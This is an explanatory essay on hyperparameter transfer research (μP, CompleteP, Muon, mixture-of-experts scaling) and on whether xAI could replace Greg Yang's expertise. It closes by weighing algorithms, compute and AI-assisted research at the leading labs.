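In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues revised Yang's work on depth with a parametrization called CompleteP. Under Yang's Depth-μP, the joint effect of changing both layers in a transformer block fades relative to their separate effects as the network gets very deep. CompleteP preserves the joint effect by dividing each block's output by the number of blocks $L$ instead of by $\sqrt{L}$, which allows larger changes to the weights inside each block. If training changes each of a block's two matrices by half, the joint effect is a quarter as large as the separate effects combined, at any depth.

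Yang and his coauthors had rejected this option in 2023 because neighbouring layers end up doing nearly the same thing. Dey's team found that for transformers the benefit outweighed this drawback. They reported that settings transferred across depth and that the method used 12 to 34% less compute than earlier parametrizations. The best published answer to the question Yang had worked on most directly at xAI therefore came from outside the company while he still worked there.

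CompleteP does not cover longer training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings do not carry over to longer runs without an adjustment, then extends a version of CompleteP to different batch sizes and numbers of training tokens. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes an adjustment based on the cube root of the training length, so a run eight times as long would change the peak learning rate by a factor of two. Combined with μP, this rule is meant to give the learning rate for any width and length without further tuning.

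### Muon, mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

New optimizers are a harder test of whether others can extend the theory. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it stretches vectors by about the same factor in every direction, whereas Adam sets the size of each weight's change separately. In its simplest form, a Muon update with a learning rate of 0.01 stretches a vector by a factor of about 0.01, however wide the hidden layer is. Yang's spectral condition requires the stretch factor for hidden layers to stay constant as width changes, so in principle the best learning rate for those layers should not depend on width. Jeremy Bernstein, who co-wrote the spectral paper with Yang, also helped develop Muon.

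The experimental evidence is mixed. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) cites a 2025 paper as a successful extension of μP to Muon. But in the October 2026 tests of hybrid models, Muon's best learning rate was 0.01 at widths 256 and 512 and 0.005 at width 1,024. Using 0.01 at width 1,024 raised the loss by 3.6% in one architecture and 7.8% in another. For comparison, μTransfer's whole gain on BERT-large was 2.8%.

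The hybrid team tried only six learning rates for Muon, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the loss was higher for every random start. Another optimizer, Sophia, kept the same best rate at every width, but the team tried only three rates, each about three times the one before, and could easily have missed a small shift.

Mixture-of-experts models bring different complications because their developers can change the number and size of the experts and how many process each token, as well as the width. If a model has 128 experts and sends each token to eight, each expert processes on average only a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch. A rule that depends only on width doesn't account for this.

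Several teams have worked on the problem since Microsoft listed it as unsolved in 2022. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives rules that cover the number and size of the experts, and reports that they still work with a different formula for combining the experts' outputs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* gives μP rules for a fixed number of experts and tests them at widths of 128, 256 and 512, far below Grok-1's 6,144.

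*Let's Scale Step by Step* describes reliable transfer for models with more than 128 experts as an open problem. The paper proposes its own method, and researchers often call a problem open just before offering a solution. Still, as of August 2026 specialists had not agreed on a standard solution for large models of this type.

Much less is available for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that Grok 4.8 had reached in November. No widely accepted version of μP for it seems to exist. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, ask whether simple solvable models of networks could one day help explain reinforcement learning. Yang's published work could not have filled this gap either, so xAI lost no ready-made method for that stage when he left.

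Researchers in other fields have also had mixed results with μP. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), about networks that speed up particle physics calculations, reports clear instability when the learning rate was transferred to very large networks. *LpWM* (2026), about models that learn to predict how an environment changes, reports that transfer worked with occasional exceptions. In *μpscaling small models* (2026), a team doubled the width of trained models and found that the best settings generally carried over. A company that uses μP on an unfamiliar design therefore has to be ready for it to fail.

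### Could a competent team manage without Yang?

People who think others could supply the expertise can point to how little of this work needed Yang. The rules fit in a short table, the code is free, and an overnight test catches many errors. Cerebras, Cohere and others used the method without him on staff, and other researchers found the trouble with weight decay and proposed better rules for depth. At least six papers between December 2025 and October 2026 extended or tested transfer in new settings. There would probably be fewer if only Yang and a few others could derive such rules.

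A company can also find good settings by measurement, without a derivation. In the Imbue interview, Simon said the leading AI companies have large "science of scaling" teams that measure how the best value of each setting changes as the others change. Yang himself recommended a similar approach in 2023 for transformers of different depths.

The opposing argument is that the published rules cover older models. A company that adopts a new optimizer, adds many more experts to its model and trains for longer changes several things at once, and most papers study only one or two. Their advice can conflict, as it does on embeddings, and their test models are usually much smaller than a commercial one. When settings interact, they have to be tested in combination, and a complete search of five settings with five values each takes 3,125 runs. Someone who understands the theory might know which three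 settings to leave alone and need only 25 runs.

An expert is also valuable for diagnosing failures. If a large run becomes unstable, the cause could be the number format, the data, the weight decay or a missing multiplier, and engineers cannot tell which from a published table. Yang had traced such failures in small copies of large models, and he knew xAI's code. A new specialist could bring similar skills but would need time to learn the code, and by April xAI had lost many of the people who could have explained it.

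The case that Yang was hard to replace is stronger for diagnosing training runs than for deriving new rules. Many researchers have derived new rules, but skill at diagnosing one company's training runs rarely appears in papers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common it is. Even for diagnosis, xAI could probably replace him. Other AI companies have trained very large models without him, so people with that kind of experience exist, though xAI would have to compete for them.

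### How useful is the theory?

The argument about Yang is partly about whether deep learning theory matters in practice. Simon and colleagues are optimistic that it does. They compare the emerging theory to physics and give hyperparameter transfer as one of their main examples of its practical value. They think a theory can be useful without explaining a whole language model, just as an engineer can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without calculating the path of every drop.

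They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that the infinite-width argument does not fully explain why transfer works so well at realistic widths. One of their ten open problems is whether theorists can explain and eliminate all hyperparameters. If theorists could do this, the tuning expertise Yang took with him would be worth much less, but nobody is close.

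A blog post from late April 2026, *Quick Paper Review*, is more sceptical. It accepts μP as the theory's main practical success but argues that people could have found the same rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. Deep learning engineers had also told the author that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models.

This is hard to reconcile with Simon's statement that μTransfer is now built into how companies scale their models. Both could be accurately reporting what they have heard, because an engineer who uses a learning rate rule every day may not think of it as theory. The point about toy models is right about the finished rules, as the spectral paper shows, but it applies less well to their original discovery. The rules look simple now partly because Yang and Hu first worked out which kinds of infinite-width limit exist.

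The reviewer softened this view within days, after reading more of the research on very wide networks. The reviewer had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but came to see Yang's work as part of a longer tradition that had made predictions and confirmed them. The revised view is more favorable to the theory but makes Yang look easier to replace, since others trained in the same tradition could continue the work.

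### Algorithms, compute and AI researchers

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published figures that seem to support the value of expertise. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, a total that includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

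xAI had more than enough chips for that. If each of the 200,000 chips in Colossus sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia chips of that generation, the site could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two weeks. Anthropic's advantage over xAI in 2026 therefore probably owed a lot to its methods and its people.

But "algorithms" covers much more than Yang's specialty. It also includes architecture, data, reinforcement learning and many small improvements to training, so μTransfer is only a small part of it. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

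AI systems might supply some of the missing expertise. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already made Anthropic's progress at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. She bases this on an investigation of the company by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers.

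Both discuss AI research in general at one company, so they do not show that AI systems can derive new scaling rules or find the fault in a failing run at xAI. Tadepalli does use a formula that gives a rough idea of how far compute can stand in for people. It makes software progress proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

A company that lost a tenth of its research labor, human or AI, would then need about 14% more research compute to keep the same pace. But the formula treats all labor as interchangeable, so it cannot measure the effect of losing a particular specialist.
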